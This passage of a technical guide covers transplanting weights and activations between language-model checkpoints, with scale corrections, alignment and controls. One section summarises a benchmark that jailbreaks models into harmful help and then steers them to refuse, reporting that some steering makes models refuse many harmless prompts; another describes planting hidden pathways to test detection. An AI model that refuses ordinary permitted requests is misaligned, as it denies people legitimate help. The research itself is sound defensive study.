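The feed-forward block transfers half of the difference. Head A takes the early model past the late model, which can happen if the late model also contains a part that works against head A and that the early model doesn't have yet. Head B moves the early model away from the late model. It may depend on a part that the early model lacks, or its output may disrupt the model. A scale mismatch can also produce values above 100 percent or below zero, so researchers should rule that out before treating such values as evidence about the mechanism.

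*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a graft that closed more than 100 percent of the gap between two models. On its measure, the base version of the language model Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations at the positions after a text, its score fell to −0.48, closing 194 percent of the gap. The paper interprets this as a sign that hybrids produce effects of their own. Grafts at the positions of the text itself closed 22 to 46 percent of the gap at layers 2 to 12.

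The shares of the gap that several transplants close don't have to add up to 100 percent. If either of two heads can produce the behavior alone, transplanting either one may close the whole gap.

The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose a transplant raises the score by 0.5 on each of two prompts, where the gaps are 4 and 0.1. Dividing the average rise by the average gap gives 24 percent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 12.5 and 500 percent, which average 256 percent. Dahiya and Blondin use the first method, and *Weight Patching* uses the second. The first is safer when some gaps are close to zero, and reporting the three raw scores lets readers check the result.

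### Late into early, or early into late

Copying a part of the late model into the early model tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the late behavior there. Copying the early version into the late model tests whether the late behavior depends on the change in that part. The formula for gap closed works in both directions. When the late model is the recipient, 100 percent means that its score has fallen to the early model's score.

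The two tests can disagree because they place the part in different surroundings. Suppose only heads A and B change in relevant ways, and the score again rises from −1 to 3. The behavior needs both late heads in the AND case and either one in the OR case.

| | Both early | Only A late | Only B late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| OR | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Copying late A into the early model gives the "only A late" column, which shows A's role only in the OR case. Copying early A into the late model gives the "only B late" column, which shows A's role only in the AND case.

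Running all four combinations resolves this, and some fine-tuning studies do so with a model's early and late layers in place of A and B. With parameter transplants, the reverse test also tests all the other weights, because copying all the late weights except head A's into the early model produces the same hybrid as copying early A into the late model. Nief and colleagues ran the equivalent test for positions. When they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the first actor's name and the last token, accuracy was close to zero, so the model needed those weights in at least one of the two places. For some models and sentences, using them in just one of those places was also sufficient.

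Loos and Eberle found both AND and OR cases in their cache exchanges. Harmful advice in Qwen2.5 was an AND case when the exchange left out the last prompt token, since it required both the fine-tuned model's cache and its weights. Reasoning step by step despite instructions not to was an OR case in Llama, since either the cache or the weights could produce it, although the original Llama already did this fairly often. For most of the other behaviors, exchanges in both directions led to the same conclusion.

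In real OR cases, one component rarely makes up fully for the loss of another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another head fails, and cite a study in which these heads made up for about 70 percent of the loss. So putting an early head into a late model with backups can have a small effect even if that head normally produces most of the behavior.

### The same input or different inputs

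In all of the procedures above, donor and recipient receive the same input, so any change in the score comes from the difference between checkpoints. A researcher can also give them different inputs to test whether the two checkpoints encode the same information in the same way. For example, the donor could receive "The Louvre is in" and the recipient "The Colosseum is in". If the hybrid favors "Paris", the donor's activation identifies the landmark in a form the recipient can use.

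That graft changes the landmark and the checkpoint together, though. To isolate the effect of the landmark, the researcher subtracts the score of a graft with the same input, where x′ is the Louvre sentence and x the Colosseum sentence:

effect of the input = score of R with act(D, s, x′) − score of R with act(D, s, x)

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used this design on 15 pairs of arithmetic problems that differ in whether a digit carries over. In 42.2 percent of cases for both checkpoints, the grafts favored the digit that the opposite carry would give, but no graft produced the complete predicted answer. The study found no sign that further training changed how the model encodes the carry, but with so few pairs and such a weak effect, it could easily have missed a change.

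### Early studies of stitching, layer resets and weight grafts

The earliest approach was stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) joined the lower layers of several image classifiers to the upper layers of AlexNet, which had an error rate of 43 percent on the paper's test. Without a translating layer between the two parts, the error exceeded 99 percent. Adding one brought the error back to 43 percent when the networks were joined after the first layer. When they were joined after the fifth, the error was 50 percent for a network trained on the same images as AlexNet and 65 percent for one trained to recognize places. The early layers were therefore nearly interchangeable, while later ones depended more on the task.

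Bansal and colleagues took the lower layers of an image classifier after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data (epochs) and stitched them into the epoch-80 model. Layers from later in training improved the model, and the lowest layers approached their final quality sooner than those above them. The representations therefore hadn't changed too much during training for the earlier model to use them. Since the stitching layer T could correct for linear changes, the result doesn't guarantee that a direct graft between the same checkpoints would work.

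Transplanting parameters from earlier checkpoints into a finished network goes back at least to *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019), which reset one layer at a time to its values from an earlier epoch, without retraining. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its starting values destroyed performance, but resetting any other layer had little effect. How far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't reliably predict whether undoing the change would hurt performance.

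When Zhang and colleagues put new random values in any layer of the digit network, it could only guess, even where restoring the original random values had been harmless. The trained layers had presumably adapted to the original starting values, so a layer can matter even if training barely changed it. In a 152-layer network, performance was poor after they reset all the apparently unimportant layers together, although they could reset about half of them at once by choosing the group differently. Testing layers one at a time had not revealed that the layers could stand in for one another.

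*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used the same kind of reset to look for the layers that store memorized training examples. Resetting the final layers to their weights from earlier epochs had little effect on the model's memorization of those examples, and the study concluded that memorization is spread over many layers.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, went below the level of layers and heads. They gave each weight a mask value of 1 if it should come from the fine-tuned model and 0 if it should come from the base model:

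hybrid weights = mask × fine-tuned weights + (1 − mask) × base weights

An optimization procedure then searched for a small set of weights that kept the hybrid's error on the task low. In the language model RoBERTa, transplanting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 percent of the total, recovered more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse for sets this small.

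Because the search uses examples of the task, it can find a set of weights that works even if fine-tuning does not normally rely on those weights alone. The result also depended on the training method. After fine-tuning with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, Panigrahi and colleagues found no small set that performed well unless they had penalized changes to the weights during training.

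## Differences of scale and coordinates between checkpoints

All of these methods copy numbers from one network into another, but the same numbers can have different effects in each network. The donor's vectors may be ten times as long as the recipient's, or the donor may encode the same information along a different direction. Even a researcher who copies everything correctly can then attribute an effect to a component when only the difference in scale caused it, or overlook a component that matters.

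### How normalization changes the effect of a graft

For models that normalize the residual stream before each block, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write one layer as

stream after the layer = stream before it + F(Norm(stream before it))

where F stands for the attention and feed-forward computation. A common form of Norm, called RMSNorm, is

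Norm(x) = g × x / rms(x), with rms(x) = √((x₁² + ... + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates, and g contains a learned gain for each one. Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned bias at the end. With either normalization, doubling the whole stream leaves the block's input unchanged, so a graft's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

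The following invented example leaves out g and √d, so that normalization just divides a vector by its length. The first coordinate is the model's preference for the correct name over a wrong one, and its value after normalization is the score. The second coordinate stands for everything else the model has computed. In the late model, head H writes (30, 0) into a stream of (0, 40):

(30, 40) / 50 = (0.6, 0.8)

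The early model's stream is (0, 4), and its own head H writes nothing, so it scores 0. Grafting the late output into it gives

(30, 4) / 30.3 = (0.99, 0.13)

The hybrid scores 0.99 and the donor only 0.6, so the graft closes 165 percent of the gap. The graft also shrinks the second coordinate from 1 to 0.13, so later layers lose most of what the early model had computed.

A large output can even look helpful when it contains nothing relevant. Suppose the early model leans toward the wrong name, with a stream of (−3, 4, 0), and the late head K writes (0, 0, 30) along an unrelated third coordinate. The graft produces

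(−3, 4, 30) / 30.4 = (−0.10, 0.13, 0.99)

The score rises from −0.6 to −0.10. If the donor scores 0.6, the graft closes 42 percent of the gap, although K has only reduced the effect of the early model's preference for the wrong name. If the early model had preferred the correct name, the same graft would have lowered the score from 0.6 to 0.10, and K would seem to work against the behavior.

Transplanting from an early checkpoint to a late one risks a false negative. An early head that writes (3, 0) into a stream of (0, 4) produces a score of 0.6. In the late stream of (0, 40), the same output scores only 0.07, even though it points in the right direction.

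Parameter transplants avoid half of this problem, because the recipient normalizes the input to the transplanted head. The size of the head's output still depends on the donor's value and output matrices. Transplanting a head's matrices also leaves out the donor's normalization gains, which all heads in a layer share. To keep the head's function the same, the researcher can multiply row *i* of its query, key and value matrices by the ratio of the donor's gain for coordinate *i* to the recipient's. With LayerNorm, the bias needs a similar correction.

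### How norms change over training

Because of normalization, a model's whole residual stream can grow with little effect on its output. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) trained models of widths from 128 to 4,096 and found that the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks kept growing late in training. It attributes this growth to drift in a scale that normalization does not constrain. The size of the logits, which does affect the loss, leveled off.

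Activation norms also grow unevenly across layers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they grew quickly within the first 20,000 steps, and exponentially with depth. A ratio of norms between checkpoints measured at layer 3 therefore can't correct the scale of a transplant at layer 20.

The later of two checkpoints can have smaller activations in the stream, so a researcher has to measure the mismatch rather than assume its direction. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint where activations were near their largest. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the median activation size fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent under the usual decreasing one. Without weight decay, it kept rising. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) reports a related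 pattern in Pythia-410M, OLMo 2 1B and Amber, where the mean of the hidden states overshot its later value.

Weight matrices follow different schedules too. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a model trained on 400 billion tokens, tracked their norms throughout the run:

| Matrices | Change in norm |
|---|---|
| Query and key | Stopped growing at around 120 to 180 billion tokens |
| Value | Grew throughout, faster in later layers |
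| Input embedding | Leveled off at about 250 billion tokens |
| Unembedding | Peaked near 100 billion tokens, then shrank |

Between two late checkpoints of this run, a head's queries and keys would hardly differ in scale, while its values might.

A few extreme activations can distort these measurements. McClendon and colleagues describe massive activations, single coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. They occur mostly at one token, usually the first, where many heads also put attention that serves no other purpose, so an average over all tokens may mostly reflect that one position. On Pythia-1.4B, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) dropped the first 16 positions and the last one, then any token whose norm was more than eight times the median of the rest. A similar filter is a sensible default for comparing checkpoints,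 with the dropped tokens reported separately, since a graft at those positions can still have a large effect.

### Scale in attention and in the logits

The softmax in attention responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. If a head's query matrix doubles in size and its key matrix does too, every score becomes four times as large. For three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Size of queries and keys | Scores | Attention weights |
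|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| Unchanged | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Doubled | 8, 4, 0 | 98%, 2%, 0% |

At an early checkpoint, a head can give the right token its highest attention weight and still copy little information from it, because its attention is too spread out. Transplanting the late query and key matrices would then raise the task score, and the researcher might conclude that the late head had learned where to attend, when it had only learned to attend more sharply. Comparing the two checkpoints' attention scores before the softmax distinguishes these cases.

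Some models also normalize the queries and keys themselves. This removes the effect of the matrices' size, but OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 then multiply the result by a learned gain, so a head transplant in these models has to include the gain. *OPEN-1B* describes the product of the query and key gains as an attention temperature with no upper limit. During that model's development, a fault removed the gradients to the queries, and the gain then grew steadily. The developers linked this growth to attention collapsing onto a few positions, and removed the gain.

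The final normalization removes the stream's overall scale, so the final gains and the unembedding set the scale of the logits. If these differ between checkpoints, they can distort the measured gap closed even after a perfect graft. Suppose the hybrid's final normalized vector is identical to the donor's, with a component of 0.6 along the relevant direction. If the donor's unembedding turns each unit into 10 logits and the recipient's, which the hybrid uses, turns it into 5, the donor scores 6 and the hybrid scores 3. If the recipient scored 0 before the graft, the graft seems to close only half the gap.

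The choice of unembedding matters in real models too. When He and colleagues decoded Pythia-1B's step-1,000 vectors with the finished model's unembedding, accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" rose from 80.0 to 92.5 percent. A long row in the unembedding can also make a token's logit larger for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In one analysis, He and colleagues therefore kept only answer pairs whose row lengths differed by a factor of at most about 1.65.

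### Different coordinates for the same function

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights. The simplest case is the numbering of neurons. A feed-forward block computes

output = W₂ f(W₁ x)

where f acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way changes nothing in the output. Neuron 12 of one run may therefore correspond to neuron 847 of another, or to none. Copying only the incoming weights of neuron 12 between such runs connects one neuron's input to an unrelated neuron's output. Copying both sets of weights keeps the neuron's function together, but still overwrites an unrelated neuron in the recipient.

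Attention heads have more freedom, because no nonlinear function separates the query matrix from the key matrix. If x_m and x_n are the normalized vectors at two positions, written as rows, the score between them is, apart from a constant,

score = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters. For any invertible matrix M, a head with

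W_Q′ = W_Q M and W_K′ = W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

has the same product, since

W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

For example, a head in run A might produce the query (2, 0) and the key (3, 0), whose dot product is 6. In run B, the same head's queries and keys are rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 2) and (0, 3), and their dot product is still 6. If a researcher copies only A's query matrix into B, the hybrid head combines A's query (2, 0) with B's key (0, 3), and the dot product is 0. The hybrid has lost the function that both original heads shared. The result of copying only one of the two matrices between seeds is therefore meaningless, whether the transplant fails or happens to work.

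The same holds for the value and output matrices. The head's contribution depends on the product W_V W_O, so replacing W_V with W_V N and W_O with N⁻¹ W_O leaves it unchanged for any invertible N.

Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, limits the freedom of queries and keys. It rotates them by an angle that depends on their position, which puts a matrix R between the two:

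score = x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

R depends on the distance between the positions. With the change above, the middle of this expression becomes M R M⁻¹, which equals R at every distance only if M R = R M. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that M can therefore only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 coordinates, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the only symmetries of an attention layer are these, changes to the coordinates shared by its values and outputs, and reorderings of its heads.

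The 90-degree example above still works with rotary encoding because it turns a single pair of coordinates. Pythia applies rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so the other three quarters can still be transformed as freely as without it.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) handles the problem by treating the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O as the description of a head. They are the right objects to compare between two models, and copying all four matrices transfers both. But the products still act on the residual stream, and its coordinates can also differ between runs. McClendon and colleagues listed the three coordinates with the largest activations in three seeds of Pythia-410M, and no coordinate appeared in more than one seed:

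| Run | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Grafting the whole stream from one seed to another without aligning them first would put an enormous value where the recipient normally has a small one, and a small value where its later layers normally receive an enormous one.

Coordinates are much safer to compare within a single run, because the weights change gradually and each neuron or head keeps its number. But the coordinates with the largest activations can still change early in training. In Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that ended up largest held the top three ranks only from about step 4,000. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the largest activation moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207 before settling by about step 5,000. If activations or weights are transplanted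 from step 10,000 to step 2,000, the two checkpoints may have their largest activations in different coordinates.

### Rescaling a graft

The usual remedy for a scale mismatch is to multiply the donor's vector v by a factor before inserting it. Two choices of factor are common sense, and they answer different questions:

1. length of the recipient's own activation at the site / length of v
2. length of the recipient's stream / length of the donor's stream, both measured just before the component adds its output

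The first factor makes the graft as large as what it replaces. This is reasonable for a whole residual stream, but it can fail badly for a component that was inactive early in training. In the example, the early head H wrote nothing, so the factor is 0 and the graft has no effect. The second factor preserves the output's share of the stream. It scales the donor head's output from (30, 0) to (3, 0), which gives the early model a score of 0.6, the same as the donor's.

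The researcher must also choose between one scaling factor for the whole prompt and a separate one at each position. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) tried both when comparing patches of different strengths. It measured a patch's size as the length of the difference between the patched and original activations, and required the final size to be within 0.1 percent of the target after rounding. It also set rules for patches of size zero, which no factor can enlarge. Using one factor for the whole prompt preserves the contrast between positions where a head writes a lot and those where it writes almost nothing, while separate factors can amplify noise at the positions with little output.

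Even in a well-functioning layer, the output doesn't match the residual stream's scale at each token. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that input normalization removes the information about how large the stream is, so a layer can only produce an output of the right size on average. It is therefore normal for a graft to be somewhat too large or small at an unusual token, and matching the scale exactly at every position can create a state that neither model ever produces.

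Rescaling can hide a real effect, because training may have changed the size of an output. If the late head's output differs from the early head's only in being larger, matching their norms removes the whole difference. Researchers should report both the scaled and unscaled results. When only the unscaled graft works, they can test whether size alone is enough by grafting an unrelated head with a similar output norm, as Dahiya and Blondin did, or by amplifying the early head's own output.

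If a score comes directly from the last stream, a test that takes less work is to hold the divisor of the final normalization at its value in the unmodified recipient. In the example with head K, that value is 5, and (−3, 4, 30) / 5 leaves the score at −0.6, so the apparent improvement disappears. Head H still raises the score under this test because its output points toward the correct name. Holding the divisors fixed in earlier layers is less informative because the blocks would then receive inputs far larger than any they had in training.

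Rescaling can't repair a wrong direction. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, then replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with the translated ones. They had trained the map on vectors scaled to length 1, so its outputs had an average length of 0.85, against 68.70 for the model's own activations. The results on questions that require several steps of reasoning were:

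| Inserted into Pythia-410M | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, through the same code | 8.8% |
| Translated activations | 0.3% |
| Translated activations, rescaled | 0.8% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |

The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the correct ones. That still leaves an error of about 23 percent of the vector's length, which may fall on directions that later layers depend on. Because the two models were of different sizes and the baseline was low, the experiment provides little evidence about how large the damage would be between checkpoints of one run. It does show that matching lengths and a high cosine similarity don't guarantee a usable graft.

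### Aligning coordinates

When two models differ by a rotation, a researcher can estimate it from their activations on the same text. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let X_D and X_R contain the donor's and the recipient's activations, one row per token, and let μ_D and μ_R be their averages. The aim is to find the matrix A that makes

(X_D − μ_D) A as close as possible to X_R − μ_R, with AᵀA = I

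The condition allows only rotations and reflections, so A preserves lengths and angles. A singular value decomposition solves the problem directly:

(X_D − μ_D)ᵀ (X_R − μ_R) = U S Vᵀ, and then A = U Vᵀ

For a whole residual stream, the aligned graft is v′ = (v − μ_D) A + μ_R. The same matrix A aligns a head's weights if one rotation fits the stream both where the head reads from it and where it writes to it. The query, key and value matrices then become Aᵀ W_Q, Aᵀ W_K and Aᵀ W_V, and the output matrix becomes W_O A.

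The averages are easy to forget. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) aligned the output layers of classifiers and corrected the bias as well as the weights:

W′ = W A and b′ = b + W μ_D − W′ μ_R

With this correction, the aligned output layer still reproduces the donor's logits on the donor's own activations, and checking this is a useful test of the code.

A can't stretch or remove any direction, so it can learn little of a task itself. But it needs activations from a varied set of texts, can't correct for directions that differ in scale, and mostly fits the directions with the largest activations. A good overall fit can therefore be poor for the behavior being studied. When He et al. rotated the finished Pythia-1B unembedding to best match the one at step 1,000, accuracy on the step-1,000 vectors fell from 92.5 to 56.6 percent, close to chance. Perhaps the two checkpoints already used the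 same direction to separate "is" from "are", and the rotation turned the final unembedding away from it. Within one run, it is best to try the transplant without alignment first and to report the results with and without it.

Researchers can also align the internal coordinates of an attention head. For heads that share a key matrix, *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) fits a single rotation to the key matrix and all its query matrices, because separate rotations would change the dot products between queries and keys. With rotary encoding, the rotation must also stay within each pair of coordinates that the encoding rotates, or the alignment changes what the head does.

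Aligning neurons calls for permutation matching, which looks for the best one-to-one pairing between the neurons of two models. Tran and colleagues describe three versions from Git Re-Basin, earlier work on merging networks. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike on the same data. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data. The third version uses gradients to search for the pairing that gives the lowest loss when the two networks are mixed. All three always return a complete pairing, even when many neurons have no real counterpart, so a researcher should check how well individual pairs match before interpreting a transplant of one neuron.

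Averaging two models can also shrink the spread of their activations. If two matched neurons have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 87 percent of that spread, and the loss can accumulate over layers. REPAIR corrects this by rescaling each unit of the merged network so that its mean and spread equal the average of the two originals. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses a coarser correction when it translates activations between models, with one mean and one standard deviation for each layer. Both corrections need a pass over data. A transplant that swaps a part completely doesn't lose spread through averaging, and resetting every unit to the recipient's statistics could erase the change under study.

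Averaging causes problems in attention even after alignment. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging the query and key matrices of two heads separately leaves terms that combine one head's queries with the other's keys. Neither original head determines the effect of those terms.

### Stitching layers that learn the task

A trained stitching layer can correct for rotation, scale and other differences at once, but it may also supply what the donor lacks. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this with ten copies each of two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer. They fitted the stitching layer either to make the combined network classify correctly (task matching) or to reproduce the recipient's own activations without using labels (direct matching).

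Any reasonable similarity measure should find a layer most similar to itself. Direct matching always passed this test. Task matching passed it only 64 percent of the time for the ResNet and 24 percent for the transformer, even though its training started from the direct-matching solution. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to stitching layers that lead the recipient to the right class through activations unlike any it normally has, which a linear map can apparently produce.

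Direct matching can fail in the opposite way. *Model Stitching* (2023) trained stitching layers to reproduce the recipient's activations, and they didn't reach high accuracy even after 30 passes through the data. Stitching layers trained on the task reached nearly 90 percent for many pairs of layers after four passes. Fitting a layer to activations penalizes all errors of the same size equally, so the layer may get the few important directions wrong. Low accuracy after direct matching is therefore weak evidence that the donor lacks the information.

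The safest way to fit the layer between checkpoints is direct matching on ordinary text that excludes the test prompts. If that fails and task training seems necessary, the researcher should repeat the procedure with an untrained donor, as Bansal and colleagues did, and with an early checkpoint known to lack the behavior. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also warns that training makes the results less stable, so one stitching layer per condition isn't enough.

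### Diagnosing a suspicious result

The first test in the table costs almost nothing and should come before any other.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Every graft does damage | An error in the code | Graft the recipient's own activations into it; the output must stay the same |
| A graft closes far more than 100% of the gap, or the model gets worse at ordinary text | The donor's output swamps the recipient's stream | Rescale by the ratio of the two streams' lengths |
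| Grafts of unrelated heads also help | Large outputs drown out a wrong preference | Graft a head with a similar output norm; hold the final divisor fixed |
| An early output has no effect in the late model | It is too small for the late stream | Enlarge it by the ratio of the two streams' lengths |
| A graft works only before rescaling | The recipient's own output was close to zero, or size is what changed | Rescale by the stream instead; try several sizes |
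| A head attends to the right token, but too weakly or too sharply | Queries, keys or their gains differ in scale | Compare scores before the softmax; transplant the gains too |
| The final vector resembles the donor's, but the score doesn't | The recipient's final gains or unembedding differ | Score with both models' final normalization and unembedding |
| Copying only queries, or only values, fails between seeds | The head's internal coordinates differ | Copy all four matrices; compare the two products |
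| Copying all four matrices still fails between seeds | The residual streams' coordinates differ | Align them with Procrustes on separate text |
| Grafts between different inputs seem to transfer little | Crossing checkpoints does damage of its own | Subtract the effect of a same-input graft, as in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* |
| Stitching works for distant layers or an untrained donor | The stitching layer has learned the task | Fit it by direct matching; stitch a layer to itself |

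## Controls, and how to date a circuit

Even after corrections for norm and alignment, a transplant can raise the score for reasons that have nothing to do with the component. A study needs at least these five controls:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Copy a part of the recipient into the recipient itself | Errors in the code, since the output must not change |
| Transfer between checkpoints on an input where nothing should change | Disruption from crossing checkpoints |
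| Transplant an unrelated component with a similar output norm | The possibility that any late component would have helped |
| Insert a random vector of the same norm | The possibility that any disturbance of that size would have helped |
| Score the hybrid on unrelated tasks | Broad damage to the model |

Copying a model's own activation back into it tests the code that inserts activations, but not the code that loads the donor. Researchers can test the loading code by copying every weight from the donor to the recipient, which should make the hybrid score exactly the same as the donor. Neither test shows whether the two models received different tokens, so Zhang and Xin also compared the length and token IDs of both sequences for every example.

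When the donor and recipient receive different inputs, repeating the transplant with the same input for both measures the disruption caused by crossing checkpoints. Most checkpoint studies already use the same input for both in the main experiment, so they need a different control. A reasonable one is to transplant from a donor that also lacks the behavior, such as step 1,000 when the recipient is step 2,000. Another is to test prompts that both checkpoints already handle equally well, since any drop in performance on those can only come from disruption.

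A single unrelated component may be an unlucky choice of control, so it is better to test many. Dahiya and Blondin wanted to show that a particular set of heads pushes an early Pythia-160M checkpoint toward the wrong name. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages, then did the same to 200 other sets of heads that also attend to names and write strongly at the last position. Replacing the chosen set improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing the others changed it by −0.023 to 0.056. In a second 160M model, replacing the chosen set improved it by 0.319, and replacing the best of the 200 others improved it by 0.316. Both results have a p-value of 0.005, the smallest that 200 controls can produce, so the margin over the best control is much more informative.

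Patching in random vectors can show that an interpretation is wrong. In the same early model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with activations from a prompt that has a different name there. The logit difference rose by 0.953. With random vectors of the same length, it rose by 0.920, so nearly all of the improvement came from destroying the original activations. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when a model prefers the wrong answer, any damage that evens out its logits raises the logit difference. A stricter random control also matches the angle of the change, which matters in studies of grokking.

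### Collateral damage in PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) systematically measured the side effects of "activation patching". They use the term to mean steering, which shifts one model's activations while it runs, in this case to make it refuse harmful requests. They don't transplant anything between checkpoints, but a transplant can have the same kinds of side effect.

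Eight open models received 15,314 prompts, selected from 27,870 in 37 jailbreak datasets. An automatic classifier, a ranking by pairwise comparison and a manual review narrowed the results to 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given usable harmful help. For each case, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen are variants of the harmful request, such as paraphrases and translations. The other ten are harmless, with five keeping the structure of the request and five reusing its harmful words. After a precise repair, the model would refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless prompts.

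Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four of the models. These are four of the 16 combinations, with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, as the general measure:

| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | 68.3% → 68.2% |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | 66.5% → 61.6% |
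| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |
| AST, Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | 58.4% → 41.2% |

CAST hardly changed Llama's MMLU score, but the model then refused 29 percent of the harmless prompts. On Mistral, AlphaSteer lowered MMLU by 10 points with almost no effect on responses to the harmless prompts, so neither test can replace the other. The classifier that scored refusals agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.6 percent of 202 sampled responses, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

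A checkpoint study can copy this design by scoring the hybrid on neighboring prompts as well as on ordinary text. For the landmark task, "The Colosseum is very" keeps the landmark, but its next word isn't a city, and "The keys are in" keeps the structure without the landmark. The transplant has caused damage if the hybrid does worse than both donor and recipient. Other changes in score aren't necessarily damage, because the late donor is usually better at most tasks.

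### Effects peculiar to hybrids

A hybrid can do things that neither the donor nor the recipient does. Suppose both models contain a neuron that fires only if *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of two heads. On some prompt, the recipient has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the donor has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the neuron doesn't fire in either. Grafting the donor's *b* into the recipient makes both values 1, and the neuron fires. It may then affect the output in a way that never occurred during training.

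Such combinations are hard to avoid, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple example. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the center. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a pathway the model never normally uses, and the transplant may then produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

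Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how to detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, made sure they were silent on every test prompt, and ran 1.4 million interventions. Checking how far a patched activation lies from natural ones at the same site, as many researchers do, didn't help on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". By two common distance measures, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

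Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. They forced the later neurons back into the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test separated false from genuine successes well when single neurons had left their normal range, with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00, where 0.5 is chance. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

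In GPT-2 and Pythia without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring for patching within one model. Mixing two checkpoints probably creates unusual combinations more often. An early recipient may also answer correctly too rarely to provide the ordinary runs that the test needs.

An easier control is to compare the effects of patching at two positions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 differed from natural ones by about the same small amount at the position of interest and at the next one. The effects on the model's stated confidence were very different, and general disruption can't explain that difference.

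To measure how much of an effect comes from a combination of two parts, A and B, the researcher needs all four hybrids:

interaction = both late − only A late − only B late + both early

The interaction is zero when the two contributions add up. With scores that go from −1 to 3, it is 4 if the behavior needs both late parts and −4 if either one is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a recovery below 0 or above 100 percent as a sign of nonlinear interaction, but a late part that works against A can cause the same result even when the interaction is zero.

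### Backup components

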